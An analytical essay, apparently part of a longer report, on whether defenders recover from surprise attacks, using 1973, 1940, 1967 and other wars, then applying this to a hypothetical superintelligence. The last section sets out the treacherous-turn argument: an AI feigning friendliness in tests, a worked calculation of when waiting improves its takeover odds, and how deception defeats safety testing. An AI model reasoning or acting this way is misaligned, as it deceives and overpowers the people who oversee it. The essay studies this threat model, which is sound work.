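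The United States and the Soviet Union then intervened to end the war. When the UN Security Council passed their ceasefire resolution on October 22, the Israelis were little more than halfway to the city of Suez. Israel accused Egypt of breaking the ceasefire and kept advancing. By October 24, when a second ceasefire took effect, it had surrounded the city and Egypt's Third Army.

Israel had the advantage on both fronts but had not beaten either opponent. Egypt's Third Army still had about 200 working tanks, and the CIA expected that Israel would take heavy losses if it tried to destroy the Egyptian army.

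### Was the American airlift a rescue?

The American airlift, Operation Nickel Grass, probably began too late to be what saved Israel, though people often give it the credit. President Richard Nixon decided on October 9 to resupply Israel, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nickel Grass* notes that his administration took four more days to decide how. The United States had no plan for supplying Israel in a war, commercial airlines refused to fly there, and most European allies would not let the aircraft use their bases. The Soviet Union had already begun a large airlift to Egypt and Syria on October 10.

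The American flights began on October 13, according to *Airlift Operations of the Military Airlift Command* (1975), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *October 14, 1973* gives October 14. By either date, Israel had already stopped the Syrian attack and invaded Syria, and the Egyptian advance was about to fail.

By mid-November, American military aircraft had delivered 22,497 tons of supplies, but only 39% arrived before the ceasefire of October 24. The Nixon Foundation's *Operation Nickel Grass* (2014) gives a similar wartime figure of 8,755 tons. Of the 29 tanks that came by air, 25 arrived after the ceasefire, and the first supply ship did not dock until November 2. The GAO concluded that the tanks and other very large items had no decisive effect on the war, but it did not make the same judgement about the rest of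 the cargo.

Combat aircraft came separately. Jewish Virtual Library's *Yom Kippur War* reports that Israel received 36 A-4 attack aircraft from American stocks, about a third as many aircraft as it lost in the war. The aircraft often flew to the front within hours of arriving.

Some evidence suggests that Israel badly needed this help. On October 12 Meir told Nixon that supplies were running low and that Israel's fate was in serious doubt. She had good reason to make the situation sound desperate, but her government was worried too. *October 12, 1973*, an analysis of the war cabinet's deliberations that day, treats the shrinking number of aircraft as one of the basic assumptions behind the cabinet's decisions. Israel may also have used its remaining ammunition more freely in the canal crossing because it knew more was on the way.

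Israeli forces stopped the Egyptian and Syrian attacks before much of the American airlift arrived, so the airlift did not rescue Israel. It probably made the counteroffensive in Egypt less risky, and it would have mattered far more if the war had lasted another month. The forces Israel had ready also depended on American help, since Israel had bought more than 270 combat aircraft from the United States between 1968 and 1973.

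Supporting Israel also gave the United States influence over how the war ended. According to the Nixon Foundation, this was part of the aim, because an Israel that trusted the United States would be more flexible in the peace negotiations. The superpowers arranged a ceasefire that stopped Israel while it was winning and probably saved Egypt's Third Army.

### Did Israel recover politically?

Israel met the military part of the definition of recovery within about four days on the Golan and ten in the Sinai. Whether it regained the ability to pursue its own aims depends on what those aims were. Before the war, most Israelis seemed content to keep the territory captured in 1967, and the Sinai's wells supplied more than half of the country's oil. In the 1979 peace treaty, Israel agreed to return the whole peninsula to Egypt.

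Gawrych attributes this change to the shock of the war, Sadat's diplomacy and determined American mediation. Egypt had tried diplomacy before 1973 without success, which suggests the war contributed to it. The CIA had already concluded in 1975 that Egypt's real victory was crossing the canal and holding some ground on the other side.

Israel's losses were also much heavier than Israelis had expected. The CIA's figures imply that 2,400 to 2,800 Israeli soldiers died, compared with 983 in 1967. Gawrych thinks the 1967 victory set a standard the army could hardly meet again, so even a successful recovery shocked the public.

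Still, Egypt did not force Israel out of the Sinai. When the fighting ended, Israel held most of the peninsula and a large area west of the canal, and it could have refused to leave. It gave up the territory in return for peace with Egypt. Its victory in 1967 had not brought peace with any Arab state. Israel kept the Golan, which Syria had tried to retake by force.

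## How defenders learn to counter an unfamiliar attack

Fresh forces do a defender little good if the attacker can destroy them in the same way as the first ones. To stop repeating its losses, a defender has to notice what happened, identify the cause, find a counter and spread it through the force before the attacker changes its method. Suppose a defender needs five days to find and spread a counter. If the attacker adopts a new method every ten days, the defender has a working counter half the time, but if the attacker changes every four days, each counter is out of date when it arrives.

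A defender can get stuck at any step. Cancian gives the example of American submarine torpedoes in the Second World War, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. Senior officers blamed the crews' poor training and bad shooting, and engineers denied that their new design could be at fault. The submarine force took years to accept the real causes and fix them.

*Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009) argues that armies find this kind of learning difficult because they depend on discipline and obedience, while adapting requires junior officers to question their superiors' beliefs. Nearly all armies go to war with a mistaken picture of what it will be like. Effective armies correct it, but most try to fight the war they had imagined and change only after heavy losses.

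### Finkel's case for flexibility

In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011), an Israeli officer who has commanded an armoured brigade, argues that armies rely too much on predicting the enemy's weapons and methods. He thinks these predictions generally fail and that armies should put more effort into being able to adapt. His subject is recovery from new weapons and doctrines on the battlefield, which is narrower than a country's recovery from a surprise attack.

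In a later article for the military journal PRISM, Finkel divides flexibility into four layers:

- Doctrine: senior leaders encourage junior officers to challenge official ideas, and the army's doctrine covers all forms of war instead of betting on one.
- Organization and technology: units combine different arms, the army has more than one way to do each important task, and it can modify its equipment.
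- Command: officers have practised dealing with the unexpected, and their superiors support them when they improvise.
- Learning: the army can collect lessons during the fighting and circulate them quickly.

According to Marcus's (2014) review, also titled *On Flexibility*, Finkel tests the theory on seven cases, four of recovery and three of failure. The best result on Finkel's scale is to overcome the surprise and devise a response that challenges the enemy in turn. The next best is to neutralize the damage, and the third is only to reduce it. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

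One of the failures is the Soviet campaign against guerrillas in Afghanistan, where the Soviet army was surprised by how ineffective its methods were. It did not recover because its doctrine was rigid and its hierarchy left soldiers little freedom to try anything else. Marcus would have liked more cases from guerrilla wars. Seven cases are also too few to show how much each layer matters, and it is easy to call an army flexible after it has recovered.

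Finkel expects AI to produce the same kinds of battlefield surprise as earlier technologies, for example through swarms of drones. He recommends including such surprises in training exercises and looking for ways to mislead an enemy's AI. His advice assumes the defender will have time to learn.

### The Zero fighter

The Zero was Japan's main carrier fighter at the start of the Pacific war. It had a very long range and could out-turn the Allied fighters it met. In its first air battle, over China in September 1940, 13 Zeros shot down at least 13 Chinese fighters without a loss. Cancian writes that the Zero gave Japan dominance in the air for about a year, until the Allies developed better tactics and aircraft.

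Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, had sent warnings about Japan's new Zero fighter before Pearl Harbor, but most Allied pilots still met it without knowing what it could do. Many tried to out-turn it and were shot down.

John Thach, who commanded a US Navy fighter squadron, read an intelligence report on Japan's Zero fighter in 1941 and took it seriously. He used matchsticks on his kitchen table to work out how aircraft less agile than the Zero could protect each other. Two fighters, or two pairs, would fly side by side with a wide gap between them. When a Zero got behind one, they would turn towards each other. If the Zero kept following its target, it would fly into the line of fire of the other fighter or pair.

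Thach first used this manoeuvre, later called the Thach Weave, at Midway on June 4, 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor. It worked, although some of the pilots with him had never practised it. That same morning, marine pilots based on Midway lost about 15 of their 25 fighters. The navy had not yet taught the manoeuvre widely. It later brought Thach home to teach other pilots, while Japan kept most of its best pilots in combat, where many died before they could pass on what they knew.

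Pilots who fought the Japanese Zero learned to attack from above at high speed and then dive away. The Zero was agile because it was light, and its designers had saved weight by leaving out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. A short burst of gunfire could set it alight, and it could not keep up with heavier American fighters in a fast dive.

The Americans learned more from a captured Zero, which a Japanese pilot had crash-landed on Akutan Island, in the Aleutians, during the Midway operation. An American patrol found the aircraft almost intact in July 1942, and by late September test pilots were flying it in San Diego. They discovered that its controls became very stiff above about 370 kilometres an hour, that it rolled more slowly to the right than to the left, and that its engine cut out if the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. An American with a Zero behind him could therefore escape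 by diving to gain speed and rolling right.

New aircraft took longer. The army's P-38 was fighting in the south-west Pacific by the end of 1942. The Corsair arrived in February 1943 and the Hellcat at the end of August, almost 21 months after Pearl Harbor. The Hellcat prototype first flew in June 1942, before the Americans had found the wreck of the Zero they captured, although popular accounts sometimes say that the Hellcat's designers copied lessons from that plane. Work on all three aircraft had begun before the United States entered the war, as had work on the first Essex-class carriers.

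Cancian's estimate of a year fits the new tactics and the first of the new aircraft. However, Japan also lost four carriers at Midway and many experienced pilots in the fighting around Guadalcanal, so learning was only part of why the Zero lost its advantage. Thach's success also complicates Finkel's argument, because prediction helped when Thach used intelligence about an enemy weapon to prepare a response.

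### The anti-tank missiles of 1973

Egypt and Syria learned from their defeat by Israel in 1967 before they attacked it in 1973. The CIA concluded that they spent those six years building forces to overcome Israel's two main strengths, its air force and its tanks. The main lesson Israel drew from the 1967 war was that its own forces needed little change.

Egyptian infantry carried large numbers of a Soviet anti-tank missile called the Sagger. *Soviet ATGM's* (1975), a bulletin from the US Army's training command, TRADOC, describes a missile that weighed about 11 kilograms and could hit a tank 3 kilometres away. The gunner watched both the missile and the target, and steered the missile through a thin wire that trailed behind it. In American tests, the first shot had a better than 60% chance of destroying a stationary tank in the open at 1 to 3 kilometres, but according to the bulletin, the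 missile did considerably worse in combat.

According to one report, the Egyptians placed tanks in the distance as bait and hid infantry in front of them. As the Israelis closed in, they came within range of Sagger missiles and shorter-range rocket launchers at the same time. One Israeli commander mistook the men on the dunes for tree stumps until another corrected him by radio.

Missiles caused only part of the Israeli losses. The CIA found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. TRADOC agrees that tanks were the main cause of losses overall, but attributes a high percentage of the early Israeli losses to missiles. An army that blamed everything on the Sagger would have looked for the wrong counter, and journalists did announce the end of the tank in early reports.

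Israeli crews found partial countermeasures within days. The Sagger missile took up to 27 seconds to reach its target, and most tank commanders in one survey said they could see it coming. Each group of tanks had one crew watch for missiles and warn the others by radio. The targeted tank could then take cover or turn sharply at the last moment, while other tanks fired towards the launch point to distract the gunner. But the launch was very hard to spot, and the gunner could be 15 metres from the launcher.

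A better answer was to stop sending tanks in alone. Artillery fired on places where missile teams might be hiding, and infantry advanced and fired alongside the tanks. This was standard practice in many armies, but Israel had neglected it after 1967. One officer told Murray that it took nearly five days to work out how to use infantry, tanks and artillery together against the Sagger.

The Israelis were much slower to share what they had learned. After the regular division in the Sinai had lost heavily on October 6 and 7, General Adan's reserve division attacked in much the same way on October 8 and lost nearly 70 of its 170 tanks. General Sharon's division attacked the next day, against orders, and lost more than 50. Murray found that the army had no way to pass the survivors' experience to the units about to fight. The southern headquarters could have done this, but it was busy issuing orders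 that did not fit the situation at the front.

The army finally got time to learn when it halted its attacks and the Egyptians did not advance. Adan met his brigade and battalion commanders every evening to discuss what each had learned that day and what to do differently the next. Each division still adapted largely on its own.

According to Marcus, Finkel counts this as a successful recovery and credits the Israeli army's informal culture and the initiative of its units. Murray agrees that soldiers and junior officers adapted well, but thinks senior commanders did not. The two accounts are consistent if the Israelis learned quickly within units but slowly between them. Even with their new tactics, one Israeli brigade lost nearly 60 of its 100 tanks to Egyptian resistance during the canal crossing on the night of October 15.

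Some countermeasures came only after the war. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Israel had added captured Saggers to its own tank corps. In 1975, TRADOC still knew of no practical way to defeat the missile's warhead, which pierced armour with a narrow jet of metal. By 1982, Israel was using tanks covered with explosive plates that disrupted the jet. Israel's counteroffensive influenced the US Army's reforms, according to Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024).

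Much later, Israel's ground forces set up a system for learning during a war. Finkel describes a centre that collects reports from the front and sends solutions back to units within 24 hours. He admits that training officers to use it has had uneven results.

### The anti-aircraft missiles of 1973

Egypt protected its canal crossing with about 60 missile units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. The missiles covered different altitudes and used different radio frequencies, so no Israeli fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all. Israel had learned to cope with the older SA-2 but had no equipment that could jam the newer SA-6.

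In the first four days, Israeli pilots concentrated on the Egyptian bridges and made almost no attempt to destroy the missiles. They lost 32 aircraft in 1,897 flights on the Egyptian front, a loss rate of 1.69%. They gave up on the bridges on October 10, and their loss rate on that front was 0.29% for the rest of the war.

The pilots also found that they could manage the risk by staying above 3,000 metres, where the guns could not reach them effectively, their jamming worked well enough against the older missiles, and they had time to dodge an SA-6. This saved aircraft, but the pilots could not bomb accurately from that height, especially while dodging, and the Egyptian army kept its bridges. On Finkel's scale, this reduced the damage without neutralizing it.

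The army found a better way to counter the missiles when it crossed the canal. On October 16, a small force of Israeli tanks destroyed four missile sites on the Egyptian side, and other troops destroyed more as they advanced. The CIA notes that Egyptian missile cover was weak opposite the crossing point, which helped. Israeli air activity peaked between October 18 and 22, and pilots could finally give close support to at least some of the troops west of the canal.

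The Israeli air force still needed a way to destroy missile defences without help from ground troops. It demonstrated one in June 1982, almost nine years after the 1973 war, when it destroyed most of the Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in one afternoon. Drones helped find the batteries and tempt their crews into switching on their radars, so that Israeli missiles could home in on the signals.

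### What made these counters possible

Both defenders had survivors who could report what they had seen. When Adan's division retreated on October 8, it still had about 100 tanks, and its commanders could discuss the day's fighting that evening. If the Egyptians had destroyed every tank or cut every radio link, the next division would have had much less to learn from, even with a good system for sharing lessons.

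The weapons also worked on principles that the defenders already understood. The Zero was an unusually good aircraft, but it was still subject to the trade-off between weight and protection. The Sagger's wire made it immune to jamming, but a human still had to see the target and steer the missile. American and Israeli forces could look for the weak points because they knew roughly what such a weapon needed to work.

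Israel and the United States also had the means to use the counters they found. Israel already had infantry and artillery, though little of either was at the front when the fighting began, and the United States had the factories to build better fighters. Both had opponents who were slow to change. Japan was still relying on the Zero when the Hellcat arrived, and the Egyptians stayed near the canal while the Israelis worked out new tactics.

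TRADOC claimed in 1975 that every modern weapon has an effective counter. Cancian thinks new technology rarely wins a war between great powers by itself, but he makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Japanese physicists confirmed within days that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, but Japan had no defence against another one. A defender that could not understand its opponent's methods might not even identify the cause of an attack.

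## Which surprised defenders did not recover

The Soviet Union, the United States and Israel are a selected sample, because people who study how to overcome surprise tend to pick defenders who managed it. INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022), a review of a book by the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, notes that surprise leaves some victims unable to learn, so they lose the campaign without ever recovering. The book presents cases in which the surprised side learned and eventually won. Finding out how often defenders recover requires a list of surprise attacks compiled without regard to how the wars ended.

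### Thirteen surprise openings

Gat's INSS essay lists 13 surprise attacks that opened twentieth-century wars, and Gat says the list includes every attempt. He does not say which defenders recovered, so the table's sorting is not his and has no other source.

The results describe each defender's position at the end of the war that began with the surprise. "Recovered" means that the defender recovered mainly through its own efforts. "Rescued" means that outside forces or outside pressure saved it, and "partly recovered" means that it stopped the attack but gave up a major aim. An asterisk marks a row whose result is open to dispute.

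| Surprised defender | Attacker | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1904 | Japan | Not recovered | Russia lost two fleets and Port Arthur, and made peace during a revolution at home |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Germany | Recovered | The Red Army stopped the invasion and later took Berlin |
| United States, 1941 | Japan | Recovered | The United States rebuilt its fleet and defeated Japan |
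| South Korea, 1950 | North Korea | Rescued | American-led forces drove the invaders back |
| UN forces in Korea, 1950* | China | Partly recovered | They held South Korea but gave up trying to unite the country |
| Egypt, 1956* | Israel | Rescued | American and Soviet pressure made Israel, Britain and France withdraw |
| India, 1962* | China | Not recovered | China stopped by its own choice and kept the Aksai Chin plateau |
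| Egypt, 1967 | Israel | Not recovered | Egypt lost the whole of Sinai |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Soviet Union | Not recovered | The army did not fight, and Soviet troops stayed |
| Israel, 1973* | Egypt and Syria | Recovered | Israel stopped both attacks and counterattacked on both fronts |
| Iran, 1980 | Iraq | Recovered | Iran regained most of its lost territory by mid-1982 |
| Britain, 1982 | Argentina | Recovered | A British task force retook the Falkland Islands within eleven weeks |
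| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq | Rescued | An American-led coalition expelled the Iraqis |

Five of the 13 defenders recovered mainly by their own means, three needed rescue, one partly recovered and four did not recover. Some of these classifications are contestable. Some readers would say the UN forces in Korea fully recovered, because they succeeded in defending the South, which is what they went there to do. India could count as partly recovered, because China withdrew from much of the land it had overrun. If Israel owed its victory in 1973 to American supplies, it belongs with the rescued states, although most of the airlift came after Israel had stopped both attacks. The number of defenders who recovered mainly by their own means is therefore between four and six.

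Without outside help, South Korea and Kuwait would almost certainly have lost their wars, and Egypt would probably have lost Sinai in 1956. Seven of the 13 defenders would then have failed to recover.

*Overcoming the Effects of a Surprise Attack* (Laaneste, 2020), an Estonian major's thesis for the US Army's staff college, also finds that outside help matters a great deal. It compares three defenders who overcame a surprise (South Korea in 1950, Egypt in 1956 and Israel in 1973) with three who did not (Egypt in 1967, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in Crimea in 2014). The successful defenders quickly got foreign troops, supplies or diplomatic support, while the others got help late or in a weaker form. Political leaders also acted decisively in all three successes. The defender's army made less difference than one might expect. South Korea lost more than half of its units in the first few days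 of fighting, and the attackers overwhelmed Egypt's army in 1956, but both armies fought on, which gained time for outsiders to act.

Laaneste wanted lessons for Estonia, so he looked for wars between small states and large ones. That choice probably makes foreign help look more important than it was for the Soviet Union or the United States. He also knew how each war had ended when he judged its leaders, which may have made the winners seem more decisive.

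Gat's list also leaves out surprise attacks made during a war already declared, such as the German attack on France in 1940, although it includes China's intervention in Korea, several months into that war. It omits Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg as well. These countries were neutral until Germany invaded them in the spring of 1940, so the invasion started a war for them. Some had more warning than others, but Germany overran all five, and only the Allied victory freed them. If they belong on the list, five of 18 defenders recovered by their own means.

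Surprise attackers have a poor record as well. Helfstein (2011), in *Backfire*, compared centrally planned surprise attacks made between 1950 and 1990 and found that they rarely achieved their strategic aims. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting back, and the most damaging ones led to particularly bloody wars. Helfstein explains this with prospect theory, which holds that people who have just suffered a loss take larger risks to recover it. A badly hurt defender may therefore fight even when its chances of winning have fallen.

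Attackers did better in the table's cases than Helfstein's finding suggests. China in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in 1968 all got much of what they wanted. His finding also concerns the will to fight back, which is only part of recovery, and a large loss can instead weaken a government's will, as it did in France in 1940.

### France in 1940

When Germany attacked France on May 10, 1940, 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones on the Western Front, and the French had 3,254 tanks there against Germany's 2,439, according to Correll's *The Fall of France* (2018). Even German generals doubted that they could win. According to *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a University of Sydney review of May's history of the campaign, May blames the defeat mainly on the Allies' misreading of German intentions. They expected the main attack to come through the Low Countries and thought no large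 army could get through the Ardennes forest further south.

As a result, French reserves were in the wrong places. Some of the best French divisions advanced into Belgium with the British to meet what turned out to be a secondary attack. Two-thirds of French tanks were outside the armoured divisions, scattered among the infantry. France had more combat aircraft than Germany, but only a quarter of them were in operational units on the Western Front. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, had eight quiet months to bring troops home from North Africa and other colonies, but did not. When the government told him to counterattack, he said he had no reserves left. Correll thinks he had some, spread thinly along the front.

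The French also wasted what little time they had. On May 11 their reconnaissance aircraft saw German armoured columns on the narrow Ardennes roads, where bombing might have delayed them. The front commander ordered the bombers to switch from Belgium to the area around Sedan, but a subordinate sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium anyway. French fighter units averaged 0.9 flights a day, compared with 4.0 for the Germans. The French high command sent many of its orders by courier through several levels of headquarters, and units under attack often waited for instructions that never came. The Germans crossed the Meuse on May 13 and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium before the French had found a way to counter this kind of advance.

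After losing the campaign, France still had one of the world's largest navies, almost undamaged, and an empire that the German army could not reach. Prime Minister Paul Reynaud considered carrying on the war from North Africa, but he resigned on June 16. His successor, Marshal Philippe Pétain, asked for an armistice the next day, and France signed it on June 22.

A government in Algiers, which Pétain's decision ruled out, would have had the Mediterranean as its strategic depth. But North Africa had little industry, the Germans had captured most of the army, and nearly all French citizens lived in the territory the government would have left. The government would have needed British and American weapons to fight its way back, so France would probably still have needed rescue.

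Historians disagree about how much French morale contributed to the defeat. May argues that the public was ready to resist by 1939, and Correll notes that 90,000 French soldiers died in six weeks of fighting. The reviewer of May's book thinks May gives too little weight to the country's deep political and social divisions. Both views could be right, since soldiers may fight hard even when their government is already looking for a way out of the war.

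### Egypt in 1967

Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours on June 5, 1967. That morning it sent all but twelve of its nearly 200 combat jets to Egypt, according to the University of Michigan's *Operation Focus*. They flew very low through gaps in the Egyptian radar coverage, many approaching from the Mediterranean.

The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* (1967) reports that Israeli pilots generally attacked the runways and radars first, so that Egyptian aircraft could not take off, and then made several more passes to destroy the parked aircraft with cannon fire. Some of the aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in the open. Israel had skilful pilots and excellent intelligence, and the Arab air forces had taken almost no precautions despite weeks of crisis. The CIA found no sign that Israel had needed secret weapons.

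Egypt had about 450 aircraft before the war, by HistoryNet's count, and lost 80% of its bombers and 55% of its fighters on the first day. The figure of around 450 aircraft destroyed that sometimes appears in popular accounts is the total for all the Arab states over the whole war. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* breaks that total down into more than 390 destroyed on the ground and 60 in air combat, and puts Israeli losses at 46 aircraft.

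Protecting the aircraft would have been fairly cheap. The commander of Egypt's air force had asked for reinforced shelters, but Laaneste reports that they were never funded. The Israelis had also learned the Egyptian fighters' daily routine and timed the attack for when the fighters would be on the ground.

Egypt still had an army of about 100,000 men and 950 tanks in Sinai, and it fought hard for two days. But its leaders had already abandoned much of their strategic depth. A few weeks before the war, President Gamal Abdel Nasser had insisted on changing a plan for defence in depth into one that gave up no ground. Once the attack began, the high command broadcast reports of imaginary victories, and it took Nasser about seven hours to understand what had happened.

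Late in the afternoon of June 6, 1967, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, the head of Egypt's armed forces, directly ordered the commanders in Sinai to retreat. He gave them no details, and the army fell into chaos. Its soldiers had to cross the desert under air attack. The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War* credits the air attacks with turning the retreat into a rout. The same desert gave Israel valuable time in 1973, but Egypt could not use it to gain time in 1967 because its troops had no protection from the air while they moved.

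Egypt learned from the disaster, though it took years. *What Political and Military Approaches Were Employed by the Arabs*, an article published by the Royal Air Force, describes how the Egyptians built hardened aircraft shelters, adapted roads as runways and formed battalions to repair damaged airfields. They also set up dummy missile sites and moved the real missiles around. From 1970, the Soviet Union committed more than 15,000 people to rebuilding Egypt's ground-based air defences. Egypt's aircraft were still no match for Israel's in 1973, but this time its air force survived the war.

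Egypt could count as partly recovered if the deadline for recovery were six years instead of the end of the war. It had those years because Israel halted at the Suez Canal and did not try to conquer the rest of the country.

### Are surprise attackers usually the weaker side?

Wirtz claims in Military Strategy Magazine that weaker states and groups are the ones drawn to surprise, because they cannot get what they want by fighting a stronger opponent in the normal way. In his account, they become fascinated by a plan that might let them avoid the fight, and they pay too little attention to what the opponent will do afterwards. Japan in 1941 and Hamas in 2023 both fit this description well.

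Strong attackers also have good reasons to use surprise, since a quick conquest kills fewer people and may be over before anyone else can interfere. The Soviet Union was far stronger than Czechoslovakia in 1968 but still disguised its invasion as a military exercise. Iraq was far stronger than Kuwait, which it invaded by surprise in 1990.

One could defend Wirtz by saying that Iraq was really worried about the much stronger United States and wanted to finish before the Americans could react. The same argument works for North Korea in 1950, but not for Czechoslovakia, which no outside power was preparing to fight for. The argument also makes Wirtz's claim hard to test, because almost any attacker is weaker than somebody.

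The attacker seems to have been stronger than its immediate victim in six of the 13 cases on Gat's list: South Korea, Egypt in 1956, India, Egypt in 1967, Czechoslovakia and Kuwait. None of these defenders recovered mainly by its own means; three needed rescue and three did not recover. In the other seven cases the attacker was weaker or about equal, and five of those defenders recovered by their own means. The exceptions were the UN forces in Korea, which recovered only partly, and Russia, which lost to a smaller and poorer Japan in 1905.

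This pattern is striking, but it rests on 13 cases and on judgements of strength partly shaped by hindsight. Egypt, Syria and Jordan looked strong on paper in 1967, and in June 1941 many British and American officials expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months. There is also at least one later counterexample, Ukraine, which was much weaker than Russia in February 2022. Its government did not expect a full invasion, but its forces stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. They had Western weapons, and American intelligence had publicly predicted the invasion almost to the day. Gat treats this prediction as an exception to the usual failure of warning.

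Wirtz argues that attackers gamble on surprise because they are too weak to win any other way. If that is generally true, many surprised defenders survived because their attackers were weak, and the historical record makes recovery look more likely than it would be against a strong attacker. If strong attackers also use surprise, the cases in which they did so mostly ended with the defender defeated or rescued by others. Either way, the record is discouraging for a defender facing a much stronger attacker, as humanity might if a superintelligence attacked it.

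### October 2023 and June 2025

Gat considers the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 a worse failure of warning than 1973. In 1973, Israel had at least reinforced the Golan and heard from an agent the night before the attack. In 2023, it misjudged both the intentions and the capabilities of Hamas. It had no informer among the thousands of men preparing that night to attack. Despite signs of unusual activity, its border troops were not even on their standard dawn alert.

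Yet the Israeli state was in much less danger in 2023, when the Hamas raiders were few and lightly armed, than in 1973, when it faced two armies with thousands of tanks. The completeness of a surprise is therefore a poor guide to how hard recovery will be, and the attacker's strength seems to matter more. Gat also points out that Israel's defences on the Lebanese border were far too weak to stop Hezbollah's Radwan Force, and that an attack there could have been an even greater disaster. Hezbollah fired rockets but did not invade, so nobody knows how well Israel would have recovered from both attacks at once.

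Israel opened a campaign against Iran on the night of June 12, 2025, after deceiving the Iranians about its plans. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli intelligence, writes for the Modern War Institute that the attack surprised Iran and that Israel's method apparently did too, since the attack killed leading figures in Iran's armed forces and nuclear programme. Israel's air force was much stronger than Iran's, so this case also fits Wirtz's claim badly.

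The attack on Iran also directly tested whether a defender can keep fighting after losing many of its senior commanders. Iran quickly appointed new ones and was firing missiles at Israel within a day. But it could not stop Israeli aircraft from bombing the country, and the United States joined in by attacking Iran's nuclear sites before a ceasefire on June 24. By the rule used for the table, Iran did not recover during that war. Its government survived because Israel killed many of the people at the top but left intact the institutions that replaced them.

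### What the record leaves out

Gat considers the objection that his list might omit surprise attacks that failed. He answers that historians know twentieth-century wars too well to have overlooked such attacks. This is reasonable, but a list of surprise attacks can also omit some of the worst defeats.

Some states are strong enough to conquer a neighbour by threat alone. In March 1939 Hitler threatened to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president gave in, and German troops then occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without a fight. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet ultimatums in June 1940 and lost their independence that summer. Gat's list omits these cases because none involved a surprise attack. Any list of wars that began with surprise attacks will tend to miss states that lost their independence by giving in to a stronger neighbour's threats.

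A defeat that left no survivors might leave no record. This hardly affects the history of wars between modern states, because the victors, the neighbours and usually many of the defeated survive to write about them. But nobody would be left to record an attack that killed everyone. Suppose humanity had come through some past danger that had either a 1% or a 50% chance of killing every human being. In either case, any historian looking back would find that humanity had survived, because otherwise there would be no historian, so we cannot tell from humanity's survival which figure was right.

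History still provides some evidence. Historians can measure how fast reserves arrived, how far supply lines stretched and how long a new tactic took to spread, and ask whether a different attacker could have prevented each of these. But humanity's survival of every attack so far is almost no evidence about its chances against an attacker able to kill everyone.

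## The argument that a superintelligence would allow no second chance

No defender has ever faced a superintelligence, so the case that humanity could not recover from its attack rests on reasoning about what it could do and would want to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed much of that reasoning. It starts by assuming that a superintelligence exists and that its aims conflict with humanity's survival or freedom. The argument then has four premises:

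1. The AI can hide its aims and choose when to attack. Humanity gets no warning, so it loses the time it would have used to prepare.
2. The AI would wait until it had a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could overpower everyone else if it tried. Its attack would not run out of strength, so humanity could not gain time by holding on.
3. It would choose a method that leaves humanity nothing to mobilize. Any survivors would lack the people, industry or leadership to build new forces.
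4. Humans might not understand the method even after seeing it, so they could not find a way to counter it.

Recovery requires surviving resources, time to use them and a way to counter the attacker, so losing any one of these would prevent it. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with that advantage would by definition win if it attacked, and the claims about its methods help explain how it could gain the advantage. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show that no AI would gain such an advantage, that a hostile AI would attack before it had one, or that its makers could keep it from wanting to attack.

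### Hiding and waiting

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates better as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In his illustration, developers test an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, they make some adjustments, and it behaves even better, so they let it out. They have learned from experience that smarter AIs are safer, and this stays true until the AI is strong enough to win.

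The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for an AI to act friendly while it is weak. It gains more from trade and cooperation than from a fight it would lose. Its makers can also shut it down or change its goals, so it has reason to seem friendly to them. Neither reason applies once the AI can take what it wants by force and resist being shut down.

An invented example shows why an AI might do better to wait before attacking. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. Attacking now has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth 30. If the AI waits a year, its chance rises to 95%, but there is a 10% risk that its makers discover its aims first. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 95, or about 86. The AI would do better to attack now only if the risk of discovery were above about 68%.

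Unlike the attackers in Wirtz's theory, this one would not be gambling out of weakness. Japan was running out of oil in 1941, but an AI that grew stronger every month would have no deadline unless its makers or a rival AI were about to stop it. It might also keep secrets better than Egypt did in 1973, because it might need no human confidants who could reveal its plans, as Marwan revealed Egypt's.

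If AIs can hide their aims well, their makers can learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, and that a friendly AI always passes a safety test while a hostile one passes 99% of the time by pretending to be friendly. When the AI passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to 9.9%. If hostile AIs passed only half the time, one pass would lower the chance to about 5%, and passing five independent tests would lower it to about 0.3%. How much makers can learn from testing therefore depends on how well hostile AIs can pretend, which is one of the main points in dispute.

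### An attack that leaves nothing to mobilize

Human attackers usually leave their victims something, because they can't take everything or don't want to. Japan hoped for a negotiated peace, and Egypt wanted a strip of desert. An AI that wanted to be permanently safe from human interference would have reason to attack people, industry and communications as well as armies.

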